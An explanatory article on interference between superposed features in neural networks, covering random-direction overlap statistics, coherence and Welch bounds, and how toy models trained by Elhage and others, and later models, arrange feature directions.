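# Structured and random interference between features in superposition

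## What is interference between features, and when does it count as random?

In the study of artificial neural networks, interference is what other stored properties contribute when one reads a single property out of a network's internal state. The internal state at a given layer is a list of m numbers, the activations, and so a vector in m-dimensional space. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by taking their internal computations apart, often treat that vector as a sum of simpler ones. Each property of the input that the network represents, say "written in French" or "contains a dog", adds its own fixed vector, scaled by how strongly the property is present. The property is a *feature*, the fixed vector is its *feature direction*, and the scale factor is its value, which for most features is zero on most inputs. With d features, values f_1,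 …, f_d and directions w_1, …, w_d, the activation vector is

h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_d w_d.

The idea that real networks work this way is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it has exceptions. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point to quantities that trained language models represent along curved surfaces and to concepts that take up several dimensions at once. But the sum is the standard model for features with a single direction, and everything below assumes it.

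A space of m dimensions has room for at most m mutually perpendicular directions. A network that represents d features, with d larger than m, must let some of their directions overlap, and it then holds its features in *superposition*. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress synthetic features into a layer with too few dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were sparse, meaning rarely active, the networks kept more features than the layer had dimensions. This works because high-dimensional spaces contain enormous numbers of nearly perpendicular directions, and when few features are active at once, few can interfere with any given one. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that some decoder must recover each feature's value from h to within a stated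 tolerance. Without this condition, any set of overlapping vectors would count as superposition, even if the features could not be recovered.

Superposition is different from polysemanticity, the observation that single neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* treats superposition as one of several possible explanations for polysemanticity. Shi and colleagues give a small example of polysemanticity without interference. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons and both directions are rotated together by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other.

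### Signal and interference

A *readout* is a map that recovers a feature's value from the activations. The simplest one takes the inner product of h with the feature's own direction, and a readout that reuses w_i in this way is *tied*. Putting the sum for h into the inner product gives

w_i·h = |w_i|² f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j) f_j.

The term |w_i|² f_i is the signal, which equals f_i when w_i has length one. The sum over all other features is the interference, which some authors call "crosstalk". Each term in that sum is the product of the overlap w_i·w_j, which depends only on the network's weights, and the value f_j, which depends only on the input. Someone who calls interference random may be referring to either factor or to both together.

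The *Gram matrix* is the table of all these overlaps. If W is the matrix with the feature directions as its columns, the Gram matrix is G = WᵀW. Its diagonal entries are the directions' squared lengths, and its other entries are their overlaps. Multiplying G by the list of feature values gives all d tied readouts. Rotating every direction by the same rotation leaves G unchanged, so G describes the arrangement of the directions without reference to neurons. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats the same table as a set of connections, where entry (i, j) is the effective weight from input feature j to output feature i. An entry that exists only because two directions had to share space is an *interference weight*.

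An *untied* readout replaces w_i with a separately learned vector v_i. Interference then depends on the overlaps v_i·w_j, so an untied readout can change it without changing the feature directions.

### Three directions in a plane

The smallest instructive case has three features in two dimensions. Take unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another:

w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (−½, √3/2), w_3 = (−½, −√3/2).

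When three feature directions point from the center of an equilateral triangle to its corners, each pair is 120 degrees apart and has an overlap of cos 120° = −½. Elhage and colleagues describe this as the best arrangement for three equally important and equally sparse features in their model. As in that model, we assume that feature values are zero or positive.

When only feature 1 is active, with value 1, h = w_1 = (1, 0), and the three tied readouts are 1, −½ and −½. The first is correct, but the other two should be zero, so their values are entirely interference. A ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, turns the readouts into 1, 0, 0, which is exactly the input. The recovery is exact for any positive value of feature 1.

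When features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1, their directions add to h = (½, √3/2), which equals −w_3. Each active feature receives −½ from the other, so the readouts are ½, ½ and −1, and the ReLU turns these into ½, ½ and 0. The inactive feature is recovered correctly, but both active ones are recovered at half strength. For general values a and b, the two active readouts are a − b/2 and b − a/2, so a feature less than half as strong as the other has an output of 0 after the ReLU.

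| Feature values | Tied readouts | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The last row is the worst case because the three directions sum to zero. Three equally active features therefore produce the same h as an empty input, and, as Shi and colleagues point out, no decoder can tell the two inputs apart. Such cases are rare when features are sparse. If each feature is active independently on 5 percent of inputs, about 95 percent of the inputs with any active feature have just one, and the ReLU readout makes no error on those.

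### Three meanings of "random"

One claim, about geometry, is that the overlaps look like those of directions drawn at random. The triangle's overlaps do not, because every pair has a squared overlap of exactly ¼, whereas the squared overlap of two independent random directions in a plane averages ½ and varies widely from pair to pair.

The randomness here comes from drawing the directions at random. For a trained network, the closest equivalent is the training seed, which determines the initial weights and the sampling of the training data. Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a toy network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different seeds and plotted the effective weights of one against those of the other. The weights that were useful for the task were clearly positive in both copies. The interference weights were independent between the copies, and Olah and colleagues call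 such weights "essentially noise". They also describe their note as very preliminary, and they deliberately undertrained the networks in that comparison. In a more fully trained pair, the interference weights had more structure but still did not match across seeds.

Independence between seeds is limited evidence that interference is random, because interference can vary independently between seeds and still be structured within each trained network. Suppose a network stores four features in two dimensions as two perpendicular pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions, and the seed determines which features are paired. Knowing the pairs in one trained copy doesn't help you predict the pairs in another, but within each copy every overlap is −1 or 0, and a list of the pairs predicts all of them. A roughly normal distribution of weights is also limited evidence of randomness.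 *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studied a trained one-layer transformer and found that the effective weights from one input token looked roughly normally distributed, but weights that helped the model and weights that hurt it occurred at every size.

Interference can also be called random in a second sense: with the weights fixed, the interference terms in a readout are uncorrelated with the signal and with one another over the input distribution. Prieto and colleagues use this sense when they describe interference between sparse, weakly correlated features as unstructured noise, approximately uncorrelated with the feature being read.

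The triangle passes this test if the three features are independent, each with variance σ². The interference in the readout of feature 1 is −f_2/2 − f_3/2. Neither term involves f_1, so the interference has zero covariance with the signal. The two terms are also uncorrelated with each other because f_2 and f_3 are independent. Their variances therefore add to σ²/4 + σ²/4 = σ²/2, as they would for two independent sources of noise. The interference is random in this sense even though the geometry is perfectly regular, because the independence comes entirely from the data.

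This sense of randomness is modest, however, since it concerns only variances and correlations. Suppose each feature takes the value 1 on 5 percent of inputs and 0 otherwise. The interference on feature 1 then has mean −0.05 and standard deviation of about 0.15. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation would be above zero about 37 percent of the time. The actual interference is never above zero, which is why a ReLU can remove it from an inactive feature. Modeling it as Gaussian noise would give the right variance but predict many false alarms that cannot occur.

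Checking a single readout also misses structure between readouts. The interference on feature 1 and the interference on feature 2 both contain −f_3/2, which gives them a correlation of ½, and the three readouts sum to zero on every input. Whether interference is uncorrelated with the signal also depends on the input distribution, so a claim that it is uncorrelated needs to specify that distribution. For example, if feature 2 always accompanies feature 1 at the same strength, the term −f_2/2 becomes −f_1/2, and the interference removes half the signal every time, even though the weights haven't changed.

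In the remaining sense, interference can be called random if no short description of the weights predicts it better than treating it as random would. This sense doesn't depend on variation across seeds or inputs, so it applies even when the weights and the input distribution are fixed and the average error of a readout is therefore a definite number.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) studied this way of reasoning in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organization that works on the theory of AI alignment. Their rule is to treat two quantities as independent if nothing is known about how they are related, and to revise the estimate when somebody notices a relation. For example, about 1 in ln N numbers near N is prime, so the rule gives an estimate of about N/(ln N)² numbers x below N for which x and x + 1 are both prime. But one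 of any two neighboring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The estimate therefore depends on how much of the primes' structure is known.

By this standard, the triangle's weights are not at all random, because "all overlaps equal −½" predicts the interference on every input exactly. The random-looking geometry in the earlier claim may not be random either. If a short pseudorandom program generated the directions, they would pass ordinary statistical tests, but the program would still be a short description of them.

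ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes judging an explanation by, roughly, its length in bits plus the surprise that remains once one has it. By this measure, interference is random if no explanation brings the total below the surprise one would have without any explanation. Interference can also be partly random. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49 percent of inputs, where a naive argument predicts 50 percent. The output might depend only on the first ten bits. An explanation can point that out, but there may be no further reason why 49 percent of the 1,024 possible ten-bit patterns give a 1, and the only way to learn the figure is to check them. Interference in a trained network could well divide the same way, into a part that a short description captures and a remainder that none does.

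Randomness in this sense is also the hardest to establish. A single good description would refute it, so confirming it would mean ruling out every description that nobody has yet thought of. ARC regards proofs of that kind as out of reach even for familiar mathematical examples such as the digits of π.

Structure in interference can come from three places. Training can arrange the directions so that overlaps are small or have a harmless sign, as in the triangle. The readout can cancel the remaining interference. In the triangle, subtracting the lowest of the three readouts from all of them and multiplying by ⅔ restores every input with at least one inactive feature, including the two-feature cases that the plain ReLU got wrong. Or the overlaps can match which features tend to occur together in the data, so that these features add to one another's correct values. In a network that Prieto and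 colleagues trained to reconstruct which words occur in passages of text, the presence of "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas".

A formal proof about a network must allow for the worst way unexplained interference terms could add up, so many small terms with no known structure can make its guarantee too loose to use. An estimate that assumes these terms are independent can be much more accurate when the interference is unstructured, but it can be badly wrong, with no warning, when there is structure that nobody has noticed.

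## How large is interference when feature directions are random?

Random directions are the usual baseline for interference because they show how much a network's features would overlap if nothing had arranged them. Suppose d unit vectors point in independent, uniformly random directions in m dimensions. The running example has m = 1,000 dimensions, d = 10,000 features and tied readouts, with k = 20 features active at value 1.

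### Typical overlap

If we rotate the space so that w_i lies along the first axis, the overlap between w_i and w_j is the first coordinate of w_j. The squares of w_j's m coordinates add up to 1, and all directions are equally likely, so each square averages 1/m. The root-mean-square overlap is therefore 1/√m. The average overlap is zero because positive and negative values are equally likely. In 1,000 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap is 0.032, which puts a typical pair within about two degrees of perpendicular.

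When k other features are active with value 1, the interference on feature i is the sum of k such overlaps. The overlaps are independent, so their variances add up to k/m and the interference has a standard deviation of √(k/m). With k = 20 and m = 1,000, that is √0.02, or about 0.14. Twenty overlaps of typical size would add up to about 0.63 if they all had the same sign, but their signs are random, so they mostly cancel.

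This calculation averages over many draws of the directions, whereas a trained network has one fixed set. The figure still applies to a single random draw if the active features vary across inputs independently of which ones overlap. The interference on a given readout then varies across inputs with a standard deviation close to 0.14. The figure does not apply if overlapping features tend to be active together.

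### Largest overlap

The *coherence* of a set of unit-length feature directions is the largest absolute overlap between any two of them. Ten thousand directions form about 50 million pairs, and some will overlap far more than a typical pair.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) bounds the coherence of random vectors whose coordinates are all ±1/√m. The chance that a given pair overlaps by more than μ is at most 2 exp(−mμ²/2). There are roughly d²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair overlaps by more than μ is at most d² exp(−mμ²/2), which drops below 1 once μ exceeds 2√(ln d / m). *Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices* (Cai and Jiang, 2011) proves that the coherence of random directions approaches this value as m and d grow, provided ln d grows slowly enough relative to m.

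For the running example, this formula gives 2√(9.21/1,000) = 0.192. Cai and Jiang also worked out how the coherence is distributed around its limit, and with their correction the median for this example is about 0.18.

Because of the logarithm, adding features raises the largest overlaps slowly, while adding dimensions lowers them much faster. The forum post *how much superposition is there* calculates the largest overlap that each random direction has with any other, averaged over all directions. For 16,000 directions in 768 dimensions, this average is 0.14, higher than for 10 trillion directions in 8,192 dimensions.

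The interference in any readout is at most the coherence multiplied by the number of active features. In the example, this worst-case bound is 20 × 0.192, or about 3.8 (3.6 with the corrected coherence), nearly four times the signal. Reaching it would require 20 active features that all overlap with the same readout by the maximum amount. Only one pair in 50 million has the maximum overlap, and the largest overlap for any particular readout is usually about 0.13.

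In a more realistic worst case, the 20 active features are those with the largest overlaps with one readout, out of the other 9,999. These overlaps are the top 0.2 percent of a nearly normal distribution and average 3.17 standard deviations above zero. Their sum is 20 × 3.17 × 0.0316, or about 2.0, and varies by only a few percent between readouts. This is still 14 times the typical interference. The chance of picking exactly these 20 features at random is about 1 in 4 × 10⁶¹, but a guarantee that covers every possible input has to allow for them.

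### Which overlap sets a layer's capacity?

Interpretability researchers have disagreed in forum discussions about which of these overlaps limits the number of features that can be active at once. In one estimate, each active feature adds noise of √(8 ln d / m). This figure came from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which a large set of points can fit into relatively few dimensions with little change in the distances between them. The noise from k features then grows as √k, so it stays below a signal of 1 only if k < m/(8 ln d). In the running example, this allows 13 active features.

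A critic replied that the typical overlap between random directions is 1/√m, without the logarithm, so the condition should be k < m, which would allow nearly 1,000 active features. Another reader noticed that the original formula allows fewer than three active features when 100 features share 100 dimensions, even though perpendicular directions would let all 100 be active. The estimate's author conceded that the lemma describes the largest overlap, and suggested using that to count how many directions fit and the typical overlap to add up noise.

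The two formulas apply to different questions. The condition k < m means that the standard deviation of the interference on a single readout is smaller than the signal. This is a weak requirement, because the standard deviation is still close to 1 when k is close to m. A rule that counts a feature as active when its readout exceeds ½ would then wrongly flag about 31 percent of the inactive features.

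A stricter requirement is that this rule classify every feature correctly on a typical input. The largest of d independent normal variables is about √(2 ln d) standard deviations above zero, so the largest interference among the inactive features is about √(k/m) × √(2 ln d). Requiring this to stay below ½ gives k < m/(8 ln d), which is the original estimate. The logarithm appears because all the readouts must be correct at once, while the individual noise terms still have the typical size. In the example, 20 active features exceed the limit of 13, and on an average input about two of the 9,980 inactive features have readouts above ½.

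The largest overlap matters for guarantees that cover every possible set of active features. *Why Gabor Frames?* (Bajwa, Calderbank and Jafarpour, 2010) defines worst-case and average coherence and uses both to analyze when simple thresholding can identify the active features.

### Fitting directions and recovering features

The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space is much larger than the number of features that can be reliably recovered from it. The bound from Garg and colleagues implies that 4 billion random directions in 1,000 dimensions have a coherence below 0.3 with a probability of at least one half. The typical interference from 20 active features is still 0.14, because √(k/m) doesn't depend on the number of features, d. But with 4 billion readouts, about 800,000 inactive features would exceed the threshold of ½ on a typical input, so thresholding the readouts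 can't identify the 20 active features.

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a linear readout needs to recover every feature to within an error ε, whichever k features are active and whatever values they take between −1 and 1. Their construction uses random directions with coherence below ε/k, so k active features together add at most ε of error to each readout. Putting μ = ε/k into the coherence bound gives a width proportional to k² ln d / ε².

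The constants make the construction inefficient at moderate sizes. For 10,000 features, 20 of them active, and an error of ½, it needs about 61,000 dimensions, while giving every feature its own perpendicular direction would take only 10,000. The construction saves dimensions when there are many more features. For 4 billion features, it needs about 144,000 dimensions.

Linear readouts, including untied ones, need a width that grows almost as fast as k². Garg and colleagues prove this by considering the table of responses v_i·w_j, where v_i is the readout vector for feature i and w_j is the direction of feature j. The table's rank is at most m. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If m is too small, every sufficiently large group of features must therefore contain a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's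 theorem, a result about how many connections a graph must have, then implies that some readout has at least 2k features interfering with it by more than ε/k. At least k of them push in the same direction, so activating those k together makes the error exceed ε. The required width is therefore at least of order (k²/log k) log(d/k). For nonlinear decoders, a width of order k log(d/k) is enough.

### How much could a better arrangement save?

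The *Welch bound* is the lowest total squared overlap that d unit vectors in m dimensions can have:

Σ_{i≠j} (w_i·w_j)² ≥ d(d−m)/m.

The sum counts each pair twice. Datta, Howard and Cochran (2009), in *Geometry of the Welch Bounds*, derive this and related bounds geometrically, using the Gram matrix. The diagonal entries of this matrix are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to d, and at most m of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares is therefore at least d²/m, with equality when m eigenvalues equal d/m. This sum equals the sum of all squared entries in the matrix, so subtracting the d diagonal ones leaves at least d(d−m)/m. Sets of vectors that reach the bound are called tight frames. For the triangle of three directions in a plane, the bound is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, which matches its six squared overlaps of ¼.

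For random directions, the total squared overlap averages d(d−1)/m, because each of the d(d−1) ordered pairs contributes 1/m on average. The lowest possible total is (d−m)/(d−1) times this. At d = 2m the ratio is about one half, so careful packing can halve the average squared overlap. At d = 10m the ratio is 0.90. In the running example, the lowest possible total is 90,000, compared with 99,990 for random directions. Reaching it would reduce the typical interference only from 0.141 to 0.134.

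An untied readout removes most of even this small difference. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, calculated the linear readout that preserves each feature's own value while minimizing the total squared interference from the others. The same lower bound applies to every linear readout that preserves the features' values. In seven sets of random directions, with between 4.5 and 85.3 features per dimension, the best readout's interference was within 0.05 percent of the bound. The remaining gap depends on how unevenly the features are spread over the available dimensions, and random directions are spread very evenly. Interference close to the bound is therefore not evidence that training has arranged the features.

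The same problem affects evidence from scaling. Shi and colleagues describe a toy model in which the loss is proportional to 1/m because squared overlaps average 1/m. A fit to language models gave an exponent of 0.91, close to the toy model's 1. But when d is much larger than m, the best packings also have an average squared overlap close to 1/m, so this match can't distinguish them from random directions.

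The Welch bound limits only the total squared overlap, and arrangements with the same total can have very different largest overlaps. *Asymptotic Frame Theory for Analog Coding* (2021) points out that any union of orthonormal bases (full sets of m perpendicular unit vectors) reaches the bound, even if it repeats the same basis. Ten copies of one basis minimize the total, but ten features then share each direction, and no decoder can tell those ten apart.

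Mutually unbiased bases are the opposite extreme, since any two vectors from different bases overlap by exactly 1/√m in absolute value. According to *Association schemes related to universally optimal configurations* (2008), m dimensions allow at most m/2 + 1 of these bases for real vectors, and constructions that reach this maximum are known only for certain powers of two. One of these is m = 1,024, where ten bases provide 10,240 directions. The table compares three arrangements of this size with 20 other features active, assuming a random sign for each vector in the unbiased bases.

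| | Random directions | Ten unbiased bases | One basis repeated ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square overlap | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Largest overlap | about 0.18 | 0.031 | 1 |
| Typical interference | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Interference from the worst 20 features | about 2.0 | 0.63 | 9 |

Typical interference is almost the same in all three columns, but the worst case ranges from 0.63 to 9. The typical figure for the repeated basis is misleading, because interference in that basis is zero on about 98 percent of inputs and usually 1 on the rest.

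With ten features per dimension, the unbiased bases reduce the largest overlap almost sixfold compared with random directions. This contradicts a claim in *how much superposition is there* that optimal placement is barely better than random at realistic sizes. The claim is roughly right when the number of features grows exponentially with m, because by Alon's theorem the coherence then stays within a constant factor of the random value.

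An arrangement can also change the signs of the overlaps, within limits. The squared length of the sum of all the directions equals d plus the sum of all the overlaps, and it can't be negative. The average overlap therefore can't be lower than −1/(d−1). In the triangle this limit is −½, so every overlap can be strongly negative and a ReLU can remove the interference from the outputs of inactive features. With 10,000 features the limit is about −0.0001, so overlaps of typical size can't all be negative, and positive overlaps must balance most of the negative ones.

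A few large negative overlaps can be useful if they fall on the right pairs. Suppose 2,000 features share 1,000 dimensions as 1,000 mutually perpendicular pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. This arrangement reaches the Welch bound exactly, even though its coherence is 1. If the two features in a pair are never active together and all values are zero or positive, a tied readout followed by a ReLU recovers every feature exactly, even with 1,000 features active at once. With the same number of features, dimensions and active features, random directions would give interference with a standard deviation of about 1, as large as the signal.

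## Does training pack features so that they interfere less?

In small networks with rare, independent features, training packs the feature directions in a way that can remove almost all of the interference. The standard example is the toy model that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. Later experiments with larger networks and rarer features produced much less regular arrangements. In the largest networks, the loss depends on the total amount of overlap and hardly at all on how the overlaps are arranged.

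### The toy model

The input x is a list of d feature values, x_1 to x_d. Each value is zero with probability S and otherwise falls uniformly between 0 and 1. S is the *sparsity*, and p = 1 − S is the *density*, the share of inputs on which a feature is active. The network compresses x into m dimensions with h = Wx, where the columns of W are the feature directions. Its output is

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

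WᵀW is the Gram matrix, so the network computes every tied readout, adds a learned bias b_i to each, and applies the ReLU. Training minimizes the average over inputs of

L = Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²,

where I_i is the *importance* of feature i, a fixed weight on its error.

Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

Σ_i I_i (1 − |w_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (w_j·w_i)².

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises with every overlap, whatever its sign. Take two equally important features that share one dimension, with squared lengths A and C. The loss is (1 − A)² + (1 − C)² + 2AC, which equals 1 + (1 − A − C)². The loss can't go below 1, and the network can reach 1 by representing one feature and dropping the other, so sharing the dimension doesn't lower it further. If one feature is more important, the loss is lowest when that feature gets the whole dimension.

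The ReLU changes this because it treats the two signs differently. When features are rare, most inputs with any active feature have exactly one. If that feature is i, with value 1, the loss is

I_i (1 − ReLU(|w_i|² + b_i))² + Σ_{j≠i} I_j ReLU(w_j·w_i + b_j)².

With zero bias, a negative overlap adds nothing to this loss, while a positive overlap adds its square.

A negative bias can remove small positive overlaps too. If b_j = −β, any overlap up to β disappears from the output of feature j. But the bias also lowers feature j's own readout by β. The network can compensate by lengthening w_j until |w_j|² = 1 + β, which makes the output correct when the feature has value 1 but still too small by up to β(1 − x) at a lower value x. This error grows with β, so the bias can remove small positive overlaps with little distortion of feature j, but not large ones.

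### Why opposite pairs appear

Two equally important features in one dimension show how much the sign matters. The network has three simple options:

| Directions of the two features | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 and 0 (drop one feature) | p/3 − p²/4 |
| 1 and 1 (same direction) | about 2p/3 when p is small |
| 1 and −1 (opposite directions) | p²/3 |

If the network drops a feature, the best constant output for it is the feature's mean, which leaves a loss equal to the feature's variance. If two features point the same way, every input with only one of them active produces an equally strong false reading of the other, and the loss is about twice that of dropping a feature.

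If two features point in opposite directions, the network makes no error unless both are active. When they are active with values a and c, the output is |a − c| for the stronger feature and zero for the weaker one, so each output is wrong by the smaller value. The square of the smaller value averages 1/6, and both features are active with probability p², so the loss summed over the two outputs is p²/3.

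Storing two features in opposite directions, which Elhage and colleagues call an antipodal pair, gives a lower loss than dropping one of them whenever the density p is below 4/7. At a density of 5 percent, the loss is about 19 times lower. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, the threshold falls to 0.16, because interference then damages an important feature to represent a minor one. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each combination of density and relative importance, and found that the best weights switch abruptly from one option to another, as the formulas predict.

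Pairs are also the densest arrangement in which no two features have a positive overlap. If we pick one direction w from a set without positive overlaps and project the others onto the space perpendicular to w, the overlap of w_i and w_j decreases by (w_i·w)(w_j·w). Both factors are zero or negative, so their product is never negative and the new overlaps still aren't positive. Only one other direction, −w, can vanish in the projection. Each step therefore removes one dimension and at most two directions, so m dimensions hold at most 2m such directions. A network that represents more than two features per dimension must have some positive overlaps.

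### Triangles, pentagons and other shapes

For a larger test, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions at many densities. They measured how much of a dimension each feature has to itself with

D_i = |w_i|² / Σ_j (ŵ_i·w_j)²,

where ŵ_i is w_i scaled to length one and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature that shares its direction with nothing else has D_i = 1. In an antipodal pair, D_i = 1/(1 + 1) = ½. The values for individual features clustered at a few fractions, and each fraction corresponded to a geometric shape:

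| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Overlaps | D_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −⅓ | ¾ |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −½ | ⅔ |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | ½ |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 and −0.81 | ⅖ |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | positive and negative | ⅜ |

A square antiprism is a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees. Both it and the pentagon hold more than two features per dimension, so some pairs of features in each must overlap positively.

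The networks split their 30 dimensions into many mutually perpendicular subspaces, each containing one such shape. A feature in one triangle therefore doesn't overlap with any feature outside that triangle, which limits how many features can interfere with any one readout. Each regular shape also reaches the Welch bound within its own subspace.

As features became rarer, the networks represented more of them, and the average number of dimensions per feature fell unevenly. It stayed at 1 for a range of densities and then at ½ over another wide range, where nearly all represented features were in antipodal pairs.

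The loss formula helps explain why pairs are so common. Three features in a plane could form a triangle, or two could form a pair while the third uses the other dimension alone. Neither arrangement makes any error when only one feature is active. When two are active, the triangle always makes some error, but the other arrangement does so only if those two are the pair. For small p, the average loss is 3p²/8 for the triangle and p²/3 for the pair plus a single feature. Elhage and colleagues regarded the triangle as the optimal strategy for three equal features, but by this calculation its loss is slightly higher.

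With five features in a plane, the alternatives are a pentagon or two perpendicular pairs with the fifth feature dropped. In a pentagon of unit directions with zero bias, each active feature causes false readings in its two neighbors, which add an average of 0.064 to the loss. The total loss for all five features is 0.32p, barely less than the 0.33p from dropping one. A bias of −0.2, with the directions lengthened to match, reduces the loss per active feature to 0.018 and the total to 0.09p. The pentagon is a good solution only because the bias can remove most of its positive interference.

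Elhage and colleagues trained this case at a density of 5 percent and found a regular pentagon. The other four features moved away from one feature when it was made more common, and closer to it when it was made rarer. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, in the best solution the other four formed two pairs and the rare feature was not represented. Training often stopped in the worse of the two shapes, so they had to train each network several times and keep the best result.

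This regularity made the paper well known, but the paper warns that some of it seems "too elegant to be true" and is probably peculiar to the toy model. The features were equally common and independent, and the networks had at most a few dozen dimensions. Later work relaxed some of these conditions.

### Rarer features

Olah and colleagues revisited the model with equal, independent features in an appendix to their 2025 note on interference weights. At a density of 0.25, fully trained networks produced the pentagon, with overlaps clustered at the values for angles of 72 and 144 degrees. At a density of 0.001, the overlaps had no clean geometry, but they seemed to have an upper limit, which the note doesn't explain.

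The loss for a single active feature may explain this. At a density of 0.001, two given features are active together on only one input in a million, so nearly all of the loss comes from inputs with one active feature. On those inputs, a negative bias of size β makes every overlap below β harmless. Pushing overlaps below β therefore lowers the loss, but rearranging those already below it has almost no effect. At a density of 0.25, two given features are active together on one input in 16, so errors between active features matter too, and these depend on negative overlaps as well as positive ones.

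If this explanation is right, the interference at low density is structured in that the largest positive overlap is smaller than it would be for random directions, which matters for worst-case bounds. Below that limit the interference is mostly unstructured, so knowing some of the overlaps would help little in predicting the rest.

### Large networks and the Persian rug

A different kind of irregularity appears when a network is large and many features are active at once. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) trained versions of the toy model with up to 8,192 features, all equally common and independent. The readouts were untied, meaning that each network learned the readout vectors v_i separately from the directions w_i.

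As the number of features grew, the networks became statistically uniform. All features had nearly the same response to their own direction, v_i·w_i = a, and nearly the same negative bias b. In one example with a density of 4.5 percent, a was 1.29 and b was −0.18, and each varied by about 0.01 between features. The individual responses to other features, v_i·w_j, looked like noise around zero, and the sum of their squares was nearly the same for every readout.

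Each output then has the form

x′_i = ReLU(a(x_i + ν_i) + b),

where ν_i is the interference divided by a. Because ν_i adds up many small terms, it is approximately Gaussian. Any nonzero mean can be absorbed into b, which leaves the standard deviation σ as the only property of the interference that affects the loss. A network with millions of weights therefore has a loss that depends on just three numbers: a, b and σ.

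Cowsik and colleagues tested the Gaussian claim by summing the cubes of the absolute responses in each readout and dividing by the 3/2 power of the sum of their squares. This ratio is close to zero when there are many small terms and close to 1 when one term dominates. For antipodal pairs it is exactly 1, however large the network. For 8,192 random directions it would be about 0.02. In the trained networks the ratio fell toward zero as the number of features grew, so these networks did not consist of small, separate shapes.

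The numbers a and b can take any value, but σ has a minimum:

σ² ≥ (p/3 − p²/4) × (d/m − 1).

The first factor is the variance of a single feature value, and the second is the Welch bound, written as the lowest total squared overlap per feature. An arrangement reaches the minimum if the table of responses is symmetric and has m equal nonzero eigenvalues.

To check that nothing else about the weights matters, Cowsik and colleagues built a network by hand. They randomly chose m of the d rows of a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular, and used each column of the chosen rows, divided by √m, as a feature direction. These directions give the lowest possible σ. The resulting Gram matrix has a repeating pattern that looks like a Persian rug, which gave the paper its title. After they tuned a and b, the hand-built network had essentially the same loss as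 the trained ones over a range of densities and compression ratios.

The Hadamard rule and a list of m rows are enough to describe the rug's weights. The trained weights have no obvious description that short. Both produce the same loss, so we can't tell from a network's performance which kind of weights it has. The difference would matter for a formal proof, which could use a short description of the overlaps instead of assuming the worst case.

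Cowsik and colleagues also derived how the loss per feature changes with the density p. When p is much smaller than m/d, the loss is proportional to p²d/m, apart from logarithmic factors. Since pd is the average number of active features k, dividing the loss by p gives about k/m, which also sets the variance of interference between random directions. They showed that no other function applied to each readout separately can improve on the ReLU's scaling by more than logarithmic factors. Such a function can't remove the interference from an active feature because its only input is the sum of signal and interference.

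### Features of unequal frequency

Some real features are more common than others. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained the tied toy model on features whose frequencies fell with their rank, often in proportion to 1/i^α for the i-th most common feature. On average, one feature was active at a time. They controlled the amount of superposition by adding a term to the training updates that pulled the directions' lengths toward either 0 or 1.

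With the lengths pulled toward 1, the networks represented all the features, but not equally well. Common features had directions longer than 1 and small overlaps with one another. Their average squared overlap was close to the Welch bound, which is about 1/m. Rare features had shorter directions and larger overlaps, some close to 1 even in wider networks. About m²/2 features were well separated. This is close to m(m + 1)/2, an upper limit on how many real directions in m dimensions can all have the same absolute overlap, though the true maximum is lower in most dimensions.

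Random directions also have an average squared overlap close to 1/m, so Liu and colleagues measured the variance of the absolute overlaps as well. This variance is zero in a perfectly even arrangement and about 0.36/m for random directions. In most of the trained networks, the variance among common features was well below the random value, especially when the features had similar frequencies. Training made the overlaps more equal in size without much changing their total.

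One possible reason is that, when a single feature is active and the bias is negative, small positive overlaps add nothing to the loss and larger ones add increasingly more. Spreading the same total overlap evenly therefore lowers the loss. When feature frequencies differed greatly, the overlaps varied more than random ones. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the most common features taking up more of the available space.

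They then measured overlaps in the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families of language models. They treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature and took its direction from its row in the final matrix, which converts activations into scores for the next token. The average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/m as the model width m increased. The data were noisy, and the paper includes no fitted line.

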